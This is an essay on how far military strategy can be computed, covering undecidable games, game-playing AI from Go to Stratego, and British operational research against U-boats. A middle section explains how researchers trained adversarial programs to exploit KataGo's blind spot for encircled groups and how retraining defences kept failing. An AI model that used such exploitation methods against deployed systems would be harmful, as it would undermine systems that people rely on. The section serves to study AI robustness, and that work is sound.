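# How far military strategy can be computed, and what that means for advantage from AI

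## What it would mean to compute a strategic decision

Military strategy is the use of armed force, or the threat of it, for a political aim. For more than a century, soldiers and mathematicians have tried to calculate parts of it, using war games, equations for attrition and eventually computers. AI programs now beat the best humans at Go, poker and Stratego, a board game in which neither player can see the ranks of the other's pieces. Some forecasters infer that because war is a contest of strategy and machines have mastered such contests, better AI should produce better strategy in war. In its strongest form, this argument implies that better AI would bring decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on a rival with acceptable losses, despite the rival's countermeasures.

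Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "strategy" covers. Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is winning a fight, the operational level is arranging fights into a campaign, and the strategic level is using campaigns for a political end. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 succeeded tactically, since carrier aircraft sank or damaged eight American battleships in a morning. It mostly succeeded operationally too, because the American battle fleet could not interfere while Japanese forces took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. But it was a strategic disaster. Japan's leaders wanted a short war and a negotiated peace that left them holding the oil and rubber of South-East Asia, and the attack made the American public unwilling to negotiate.

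That plan failed because of bad strategic judgment, and more accurate bombing would not have saved it. Strategic judgment means deciding what a war is for, whether to fight it, and which military results would serve that aim. A machine could be superb at bombing runs and shipping schedules without making any of those decisions.

### Computable, tractable, learnable

"Strategy can be computed" can mean three different things, which people often confuse. A problem is computable if some fixed procedure always ends with the right answer. It is tractable if someone could run such a procedure with the time and computing power realistically available to them. It is learnable, as the term is used here, if a program can become good at it from examples or practice, even though nobody has a procedure that guarantees the right answer.

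Deciding who wins from a given Go position is computable. But *Games, Puzzles, and Computation* (Hearn, 2006) notes that under Japanese rules the problem belongs to a class whose difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the board. Nobody should therefore expect an efficient method for perfect play on boards of every size. Programs still learned to beat the champions, because they only had to play better than a human, which is much easier than playing perfectly.

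### Games that no procedure can decide

The limits that sound most dramatic concern computability. A family of yes-or-no problems is undecidable when no algorithm finishes with the correct answer for every problem in the family. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable Problems*, describes a one-move game, played on a given computer program, for which the problem of whether player A can win is undecidable across all programs. Player A names a positive whole number and wins if the program stops within that many steps. Otherwise player B wins.

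A can win by naming a large enough number if the program eventually stops, but not if it runs forever. So a procedure that could always determine who wins could also determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program H that reads another program's code, stops if that program would run forever when given its own code, and runs forever if that program would stop. When given its own code, H would then stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

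A winning plan can exist even when there is no method for finding it. Another example in Poonen's survey is a three-move game, devised by Michael Rabin in 1957, in which player B has a winning reply to every opening by player A, but no program can find one each time. The game uses a set of whole numbers, S, whose members a program can list one after another. Infinitely many numbers lie outside S, but no program can list an infinite collection of them. A names a number, B names a second, and A then wins only by giving the position in the list where their sum appears. B therefore wins if the sum is outside S, and B can always choose a number that makes it so. But a program that found such a reply to every opening could be run on all the openings in turn to list infinitely many numbers outside S, which no program can do.

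Both games let the players name numbers of unlimited size, which no army can do. Hearn's result is more unsettling because his game has only finitely many positions. The result depends on imperfect information, meaning that the players do not all know the full state of the game. In his game, two teammates face one opponent. On every turn the opponent asks each teammate for the next symbol in a record of some program's run. Each teammate has two copies of this record in progress, and the opponent chooses which copy to ask about. Neither teammate sees what the other is asked or how the other answers.

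The opponent can let one teammate's copy get exactly one stage ahead of the other's, then check that the later stage follows correctly from the earlier one, which takes only a small, fixed amount of memory. Neither teammate can tell when this is happening, so the only safe policy is to recite the true record. The team can therefore guarantee a win exactly when the program reaches a successful end, and no procedure can decide that for all programs. A game with finitely many positions must eventually repeat itself, but Hearn points out that some of the players cannot tell when it is repeating. Correct play therefore depends on the entire history, which the players have to remember because the board does not record it, and there is no limit on how much memory this can take.

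The problem can be undecidable even without teammates. Auger and Teytaud (2012), in *The Frontier of Decidability in Partially Observable Recursive Games*, considered a player's chance of winning rather than whether the player could guarantee a win. They proved that no algorithm can determine this chance for all two-player games with hidden information, even within a margin of error.

Mathematicians built all of these games for the purpose, but *Magic: The Gathering* is a commercial card game. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to build a general-purpose computer inside a two-player game with a tournament-legal deck. Creature tokens act as the memory. Each token's type represents a stored symbol, and its strength represents that symbol's distance from the point the computer is reading. Cards of the form "whenever one of these dies,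 create one of those" act as the program. One player wins if the computation stops, and the game is a draw if it never does. Once the computation begins, all the cards are on the table and the rules dictate every remaining move, but no procedure can determine how every such game will end.

The case that sounds most like war is Rengo Kriegspiel, a blind team form of Go. Four players, two to a side, sit facing away from one another while a referee keeps the only true board and tells them when a move is illegal or a capture occurs. Churchill and colleagues mention a conjecture that this game is undecidable and credit it to Auger and Teytaud. But Auger and Teytaud's own open question is about phantom Go, a version in which the players cannot fully observe the board. None of these works contains a proof either way. Hearn called Rengo Kriegspiel only "potentially" undecidable. He also noted that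 American players use a rule against recreating any earlier position of the whole board, which limits the game's length and makes it decidable.

### Why this does not put war beyond calculation

That last detail matters more than the conjecture, because a contest with finitely many positions, finitely many moves and a limit on its length is decidable in principle. One can list every possible course of play and work backwards from the ends. Auger and Teytaud prove something similar for games with hidden information that are certain to finish, showing that brute-force search can approximate a player's prospects to any desired accuracy. A war has a finite number of soldiers and shells, and a model of it could be limited to a century of decisions, one every second, without excluding anything a government cares about.

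A problem that is decidable in principle can still be too hard to solve in practice. Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch (2020), in *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning*, studied teams of robots racing through a network of gates, where each player sees only the gates within reach of its own robot. With no limit on the number of moves, many versions of the race are undecidable. If the gates wear out, which limits the number of moves, the race becomes decidable, but for nearly every kind of gate, no method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size can solve every case. Programs already play Go well despite this kind of obstacle, so it need not prevent good play.

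Poonen notes near the start of his survey that undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question, such as "Should Japan attack in December 1941?", cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

The theorems do not give human generals an advantage either. If no procedure decides every position in a game, a staff officer cannot have one. Hearn allows for players with a non-algorithmic source of good moves, but nobody has shown that generals have one. Undecidability is therefore a poor argument for keeping humans in charge of strategy.

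### Rules, moves and a score

When players act in secret or at the same moment, the solution game theorists usually look for is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose that an attacker can strike through a northern or a southern pass, and that the defender has one reserve, which can stop an attack at whichever pass it guards. An unopposed attack is worth 3 to the attacker in the north and 1 in the south. If the reserve goes north with probability *q*, attacking in the north yields 3(1 − *q*) on average and attacking in the south yields *q*. The defender does best to make these equal, which gives *q* = 3/4. Similarly, if the attacker goes north with probability *p*, it gains 1 − *p* on average when the reserve is in the north and 3*p* when the reserve is in the south. The attacker does best to make these equal, which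 gives *p* = 1/4. The attacker should usually choose the less valuable pass, because the defender will usually be guarding the other one. Either side could publish its probabilities without losing anything, as long as it kept each actual choice secret.

That guarantee holds only for contests between two players with strictly opposed interests. It does not hold when there are allies to consider, or when both sides can lose, as in a nuclear war. Hidden information also makes the calculation much larger. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2018) analyses a form of chess in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces but may privately scout part of the board. A player does not know what the opponent knows or has chosen to find out, and on average many more positions fit what the player has seen than in two-player limit poker.

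These are difficulties of scale, which computers handle well. Choosing the numbers 3 and 1 is a different kind of difficulty, because somebody has to decide what the passes are worth before there is anything to calculate. If an attack through the southern pass would bring a neutral neighbour into the war, the 1 is wrong, and no calculation from the original table will reveal the error.

Hearn requires a game to have a finite number of positions, an easy way to find the legal moves, and a definite question about who can force a win. *Regular Games* (2025) presents a formal language that can express every finite turn-based game, including those with chance and hidden information. Unlike a game, war has no rules that fix the possible moves and outcomes in advance. A government can introduce a weapon its enemy has never heard of, persuade a third country to close its ports, or settle for less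 than it wanted a year earlier. Afterwards, the two sides may not agree on who won.

In game theory, imperfect information means not knowing what the other players have done, while incomplete information, in Hearn's usage, means not knowing their payoffs or the strategies open to them. Go has neither problem, and a standard poker game has only hidden cards. War has both, along with adversarial uncertainty, which comes from an opponent who hides, deceives and changes behaviour in response to you.

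### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay use this difference to argue that AI will make people more important in war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) splits a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether the object in an image is a tank. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In the same way, machine learning makes prediction easier and so raises the demand for good data and clear judgment. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), in the journal *International Security*, develops the argument at length and adds that war may not supply such data and judgment to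 the degree that commerce does.

How far a machine can replace a person then depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

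The enemy can also move a task from one box to another. If AI becomes good at solving a given problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change the problem by corrupting the data, adopting tactics that were absent from the system's training data, or presenting targets that are morally awkward to strike. They forecast wars that may drag on and end ambiguously, which is nearly the opposite of decisive advantage.

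Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, denied that anyone could build a model of war that a commander could rely on at any moment. He argued that commanders must sooner or later fall back on innate talent, and that "talent and genius operate outside the rules". His targets included contemporaries who derived the conduct of campaigns from the geometry of supply lines. The objection is strong against them but weaker than it looks against modern AI, because a Go program doesn't follow written maxims either. It uses patterns, learned from millions of positions, that its makers could not have put into words, which is close to what Clausewitz meant by talent.

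The reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that machines may be able to learn judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede part of this, writing that one human judgment can govern many automated decisions where people can specify in advance what to do in which conditions. The reply can go further, because much of what is called strategic judgment is prediction. In 1941, for example, Japan's leaders had to predict whether losing a fleet would make the United States negotiate or fight harder, and they got it wrong. Machines also wouldn't need to be very accurate to outperform people, since Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves point to a large literature on the psychological obstacles to clear judgment in politics. If machines came to forecast how governments will react better than cabinets do, judgment would no longer be the scarce complement to prediction, and the economic argument would be much weaker.

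The main obstacle to learning strategic judgment is a lack of examples with clear outcomes. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, each with an undisputed result. Wars are few and unlike one another, and historians still argue about what decided them. Simulations can generate any number of artificial wars, but a program trained on them will learn the idea of war held by whoever wrote the rules and scoring. A program trained on past commanders' decisions would learn to imitate their mistakes along with their skill. Success at games is therefore weak evidence that machines have learned strategic judgment, though these obstacles don't prove that they can't. One part of that judgment, choosing the aims of a war, may not be a matter of skill at all. Even if a program could predict very accurately which aims a population would support, that would not settle who has the right to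 choose them.

General argument does not go much further than this, and the rest depends on what happened when people tried to calculate strategy. Four questions help assess each attempt. What did people compute? Did that quantity match the political aim, or was it a proxy, such as enemy dead or targets struck, used because the aim itself could not be counted? How quickly did errors show? Every game of Go ends with a known result, but a government can pursue a mistaken strategy for years while collecting encouraging figures. How did the opponent adapt once the calculation was in use?

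## Games that machines have mastered, from Go to Stratego

Most of those questions have unusually good answers in games. The whole aim in Go is to win, and a Go program computes its chance of doing so. Its mistakes usually show within hours. The exception is how the opponent adapts, which is hard to answer even in Go.

### Learning by self-play

Most of the programs described here learned by self-play, playing very many games against versions of themselves. The central part of such a program is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. From a position, it calculates a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning, both of which are close to random at first.

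The program plays both sides of a game until one side wins. Suppose the network had estimated White's chances at 40% in some position, and White went on to win. Training then adjusts the network to rate White's chances slightly higher in that position and others like it. Training also makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the estimate predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The program learns very little from a single game, because a bad move can precede a lucky win, but the luck averages out over millions of games. Because the program plays itself, its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does, so the practice never becomes too easy.

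Search improves the choice of move during play. The program builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, spending most of its effort on lines that the network rates highly. Each pass through the tree is called a visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play. In KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, search is also used in training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves that ranked highest in the search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

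DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games as well as games against itself. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4-1 in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3-0 in 2017. Its successor AlphaZero needed no human examples.

### Hidden pieces

For some years, humans seemed likely to keep their lead over machines in games with hidden information. In Go the best move depends only on the position, but in Stratego the value of attacking with an unknown piece also depends on what the opponent thinks it is, and so on how often the attacker would have tried the same thing with a weaker piece. Simple self-play tends to cycle between strategies in such games. In the earlier example of the two mountain passes, an attacker who finds the north open will attack there, the defender will learn to guard it, the attacker will switch to the south, and the defender will follow. They may repeat this cycle without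 ever settling on the right mixture of north and south.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, dealt with this by adding a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. The penalty damps the swings until the strategy settles. The settled strategy becomes the new reference, and repeating the process moves play towards an equilibrium. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, report that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on a popular website in April 2022, which put it third in the rankings. It used no search, because Stratego has too many hidden possibilities for the methods that worked in poker.

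The program Ataraxos, first released in November 2025, went well beyond that. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the winner is usually the first to capture the other's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Early in training, they made large changes to the strategy and pulled it strongly towards random play to keep it from swinging back and forth. They then reduced both the changes and the pull.

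They also trained a third network to guess the hidden pieces. It learned from finished self-play games, where the identity of every piece is known. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible boards consistent with the game so far. It tries its candidate moves on these boards, plays each one forward for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated chances of winning in the resulting positions. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the candidates that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This took about 1.26 seconds a move.

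Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games were spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He earned $100 for each win. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars and took 163 million games, using roughly one five-hundredth of the computation needed to train DeepNash.

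In games with hidden information, unlike in Go, a search that assumes the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy can recommend moves that the opponent can exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game. One player secretly chooses heads or tails and the other guesses. A correct guess of heads pays the guesser 1, a correct guess of tails pays 2, and a wrong guess pays nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two-thirds of the time. If the hider does this, guessing heads earns 2/3 × 1 on average and guessing tails earns the same, 1/3 × 2, so the search could recommend guessing tails every time. A hider who notices will always choose heads, and the guesser will earn nothing.

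Ataraxos faces a version of this problem, because its estimates of hidden pieces come from games it played against itself. To reduce the risk, its search makes only one small adjustment to the strategy learned in training. Kubicek and colleagues point out that this also limits how much the search can help.

A different method worked for fog-of-war chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, usually no more than a million. On each move it analyzes a random sample of a few hundred, using Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, to estimate who is winning. Running on consumer hardware, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16-4.

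Generals.io looks more like a war. Two players command growing armies on a grid, see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and move simultaneously every half second. Captured land produces troops, so early gains compound. A player wins by taking the square that holds the enemy's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest humans 189-67 and 32-18, and came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder.

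The program also seems to have learned to reason about what it can't see. In one part of its network, activity tended to concentrate on the likely position of the enemy general. After first contact, but before the general was revealed, the peak fell on the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. Straka and colleagues have not shown that the program uses this signal to choose moves, but hidden information no longer keeps the best human players ahead of machines.

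### The argument from command and control

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre makes the strongest case that these victories matter for war. He looks at StarCraft II and Dota 2, two real-time computer games in which players see only part of the map. The machines had the same units, resources and information as the humans, and their units were no faster. Any advantage therefore had to come from processing information, making decisions and giving orders, which soldiers together call command and control. If software can do this so much better than people in a game, an army that used it might defeat an otherwise equal army without it.

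OpenAI Five, a team of five Dota 2 programs, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. It countered attacks faster than people could, even with a 200-millisecond delay meant to match human reactions. It also moved its characters around the map more flexibly than human teams did, and timed joint attacks to do exactly the damage required.

The newer results largely answer the objection that machines won these games through reflexes and eyesight. The earlier programs took in the whole visible map at once, while a human has to look at one part at a time, and Scharre says they seemed to rely on small-unit tactics, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. In Stratego, players take turns and have minutes in reserve, so fast reactions help little. In Generals.io, players can give at most one order every half second. A program must benefit from never wasting an order through inattention,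 but it cannot win by giving ten times as many orders as its opponent.

Games are usually designed to give both sides equal forces, but wars seldom start that way. A Go match in July 2026 gives some idea of how far better play can make up for a worse position. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, put his starting lead in the deciding game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. Shin lost the first game with the same handicap but won the other two.

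The conditions favoured him in other ways. KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, while he had five hours. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large area early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), observed that top players facing an AI have to avoid fights where they can to keep a lead like this.

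Under those conditions, KataGo's advantage over the best human was worth about two stones, which is large among professionals but not unlimited. A country with inferior command software but more shells, or a better defensive position, might steer towards a simpler contest, as Shin did. The command-and-control argument therefore supports a real military advantage, mostly at the tactical and operational levels, but does not show that it would be decisive.

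### What the games supplied

All these programs depended on an exact simulator, fixed rules, a clear winner and a great many repetitions. Military tasks differ considerably in how far they meet these conditions.

The Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor. Straka and colleagues checked it by replaying 10,000 randomly chosen ranked games, and it matched the real game on every square of every turn. Some military problems can be simulated in a similar way. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, and Scharre describes a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency in which an AI pilot beat an experienced human 15-0 in simulated dogfights. But there is no comparable set of records for checking a model of how a brigade behaves after a week without sleep, or how a government responds to a blockade. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to decisions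 "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

The Dota 2 program relied on fixed rules more than its win rates suggest. Whenever the game's makers added a character, an item or a new map, OpenAI's engineers had to modify the program by hand, which they called "surgery". In one match, the audience chose a bad team of characters for the program, which kept using familiar tactics that didn't suit them. These changes were modest and not designed to defeat the program, unlike those that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect from a clever adversary.

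A program can struggle to learn a game even when the winner is clear. At the start of training, the Generals.io program moved almost at random and rarely found the enemy general, so it had almost no victories to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the two generals a few squares apart and gradually increasing the distance. They also tested rewards for intermediate progress, which are proxies for winning. These rewards gave the program a lead of 150 rating points after one day of training, but only 90 after two. The final version learned from wins and losses alone. A program can do without proxies if it can keep playing until it has learned enough from real results, but a commander halfway through a war has to rely on them.

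The agent in Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* practiced for a total of 260 billion timesteps, which would take thousands of years at the speed humans play. By contrast, there have been roughly a hundred wars between states since 1815, depending on how one counts. Smaller parts of war recur much more often. Crews fire thousands of shells and fly thousands of drone sorties, and software can learn from the outcomes if someone records them. Decisions about whether to fight and when to stop recur least.

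Self-play also works less well when a program needs people to cooperate with it. Scharre notes that programs for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, must train on human data because self-play alone produces behaviour unlike that of the humans they have to work with. A government holding a coalition together also needs people to cooperate with it.

### The attack on KataGo

The programs described so far played opponents who were trying to play well. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against an opponent trained only to beat it.

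The researchers started a new network with random weights and had it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained this adversary only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it did. The researchers could run KataGo on any position, but the attack did not use KataGo's weights. Because a new network learns little from losing every game, the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and then ones that searched more deeply.

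The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. It then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a handwritten rule and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, and a human would normally take them, but its network badly underestimates the danger. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring and wins.

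With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet it lost 97% of its games to this adversary. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 test games at ten million visits a move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary can beat KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats the best professionals, who would easily beat those amateurs, so these players cannot be ranked in a single order of strength. A ranking based on games against normal opponents did not show that such a weak player could win.

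People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that strangers were running on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Pelrine had no access to the program he was playing, so keeping it secret would not have protected it. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs.

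### Retraining against the attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. One defence trained a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to resist. The other replaced KataGo's neural network design with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the blind spot. The table gives the results for attacks based on rings of stones.

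| Program attacked | Search visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

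The rows involve different adversaries, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that KataGo was getting worse. Retraining made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. None of the defences removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, unrelated to rings, that made the December 2023 version give away two stones for no benefit and lose. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

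Researchers concluded that it is easy to defend a Go program against any fixed attack, but that a newly trained attacker can still beat the defence. No defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed this. Similar weaknesses have been found in the fighting game Street Fighter, for which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several self-play methods. Programs trained as exploiters eventually won more than half their games against the programs each method produced.

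Self-play may be part of the cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and plays the same way. A program that never encounters a threatened ring in self-play does not learn to recognise one. Learning patterns was also not enough to master Nim, a much simpler matchstick game with a known perfect strategy, according to research described in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

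### An opponent who studies you

Niemeijer's matches against Ataraxos are only weak evidence that it has no exploitable weakness. He had three weeks to look for one in an opponent that could not change, and he won once in 20 games. But people, including professionals, had used and analysed KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. If thousands of players could miss such a large weakness for three years, one expert could easily miss one in 20 games. DeepNash and Ataraxos may well be harder to attack than KataGo, though, because their training methods were designed to approach an equilibrium, which in theory no opponent can exploit.

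The attackers had a copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked, and they knew it would not change. An enemy might lack these advantages, because a military program would be secret and its owners could keep updating it. Still, armies capture equipment, spies steal software, and a system built on a commercial model may share that model's weaknesses. Pelrine's victories suggest that practice against one copy can be enough to beat another.

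Programs can also learn from their opponents. When professional poker players found situations that the program Libratus handled badly, its developers had it work on those parts of the game overnight. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against deliberately flawed players as well as strong ones, so that it learns to profit from mistakes rather than just play safely. Software might also find human commanders' weaknesses by analyzing their past decisions. In a war between two armies with good AI, much could depend on which side found the other's weaknesses first and how quickly it could fix its own. The side whose AI played better on average would not necessarily be faster at either.

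Discovering a flaw also does more harm in war than in a game. KataGo lost thousands of games to its adversaries, and its developer only had to add some positions to the training data and continue training. The nine-round defence required the program to be beaten repeatedly before it improved. An army whose planning software has a comparable flaw may discover it by losing a division, and it can't replay the battle with the flaw corrected. An enemy who finds the flaw also doesn't have to exploit it immediately. The enemy can lose minor engagements in the ordinary way, let the software build up an excellent record, and exploit the flaw only in a battle that decides the war. If the software resembled KataGo, it would still be predicting victory almost until the end.

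## Operational research in the Battle of the Atlantic

In the Battle of the Atlantic, from 1939 to 1945, German submarines known as U-boats tried to cut off Britain's supplies of food and fuel. Convoys sailed every few days, aircraft flew thousands of patrols, and their crews filed reports. No war provides anything close to the millions of repeated games from which a Go program learns, but British scientists learned enough from these reports to change how ships sailed and how aircraft attacked. Their work is probably the clearest success of wartime calculation.

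The U-boats of the time were closer to torpedo boats that could dive than to modern submarines. According to Timothy Walton's (2015) study of the British research, a typical boat could travel only about 28 miles under water at 6 knots before its batteries ran out, so it had to surface to recharge and to keep up with a convoy. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, spread them in a line across a convoy's likely route. The first to sight the convoy radioed its position, and the others gathered into a "wolf pack" and attacked at night on the surface, where British sonar could not find them. Aircraft could attack a surfaced boat, but its lookouts often saw them early enough for the boat to dive.

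In March 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett, who had fought at Jutland as a young naval officer, became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the branch of the Royal Air Force that patrolled the sea. That summer he set up its section for operational research, the use of data and mathematics to improve military operations already under way. The section never had more than about 25 members, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Another physicist, E. J. Williams, took over when Blackett moved to the Admiralty in January 1942, and the biologist C. H. Waddington later led it and wrote its history.

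A naval reservist named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, already had a mathematical analysis of convoy defence in print by early 1918. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, whose writer later found the analysis in the Admiralty's vaults, reports that it went unheeded. Blackett's scientists had the advantage of working inside the headquarters, where they could read secret reports and argue with the officers who gave the orders.

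Much of the operational researchers' skill lay in knowing how little a few results prove. In a 1941 note, Blackett imagined a weapon A that should be 50% more effective than a weapon B, but that had scored two successes in action to B's four. If crews used the two equally often and A really was 50% better, B would still score at least four of the six successes about 18% of the time.

### Attacking U-boats from the air

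Early in the war, aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down. According to Brian McCue's review of *Blackett's War*, a 2013 history of the analysts' work, planners based this setting on how deep they estimated a U-boat could dive before the aircraft arrived, which was on average 50 seconds after the U-boat disappeared. Williams analysed the attacks made up to August 1941 and found that only about 1% had definitely sunk the U-boat and another 2.5% had probably done so.

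Williams realised that crews should aim at the U-boats they could locate rather than at the average U-boat. In 50 seconds a boat could also travel some distance in an unknown direction, so even a charge at exactly the right depth would probably miss. In about 40% of attacks, though, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the crew knew roughly where it was. Williams estimated that such a boat was about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. But a 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet did little damage to a boat on or near the surface.

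The remedy was to set the charges to explode at 25 feet, but no detonator could do this until July 1942. The analysts had pressed for a more powerful explosive, which arrived in April 1942. They wanted it because the chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal sphere grows with the cube of the sphere's radius, so a 20% larger radius makes a charge nearly three-quarters more effective.

Kill rates were still disappointing at the end of 1942. The air staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the analysts wanted more small ones. Photographs taken during attacks showed a more basic problem with aiming. Crews believed their errors along the line of flight were about 20 yards, but the photographs showed errors of 50 to 60. Crews had been instructed to aim ahead of a moving U-boat and were overdoing it, so the typical line of charges was centred some 60 yards in front of the conning tower. The analysts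 used the measured errors to calculate the best gap between charges. They concluded that increasing it from 36 feet to 100 would raise the share of attacks that destroyed a U-boat from 19% to 26%, and Coastal Command adopted the change in March 1943.

Repainting aircraft helped them get close enough to U-boats to attack. In nearly 40% of sightings up to May 1941, the U-boat was already diving when first seen, and in another 20% only its periscope was showing, so these boats had seen the aircraft first. Many aircraft were painted black underneath to hide them from searchlights, but a U-boat's lookout usually saw them against bright cloud. An aircraft's underside is lit mainly by light reflected from the sea, which is about a twentieth as strong as light from the sky. Even white paint therefore looks dark from below, and black looks much darker. One group of squadrons had already asked for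 lighter paint, and the analysts supported the request. By the end of 1941 the aircraft had white sides and undersides. Walton reports that this raised detections of unsubmerged U-boats by 20%, although worse training of U-boat crews may have contributed.

By 1944 about 40% of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, up from 2 or 3% in 1941. The analysts were sometimes wrong. They put considerable effort into a low-level bombsight that failed and were pessimistic about the one that eventually worked.

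### How large should a convoy be?

Royal Navy doctrine was against large convoys. While studying how well escorts protected merchant ships, Blackett noticed that convoys lost about the same number of ships whatever their size. A ship was therefore safer in a large convoy. Before he recommended larger convoys, he asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to cross to America.

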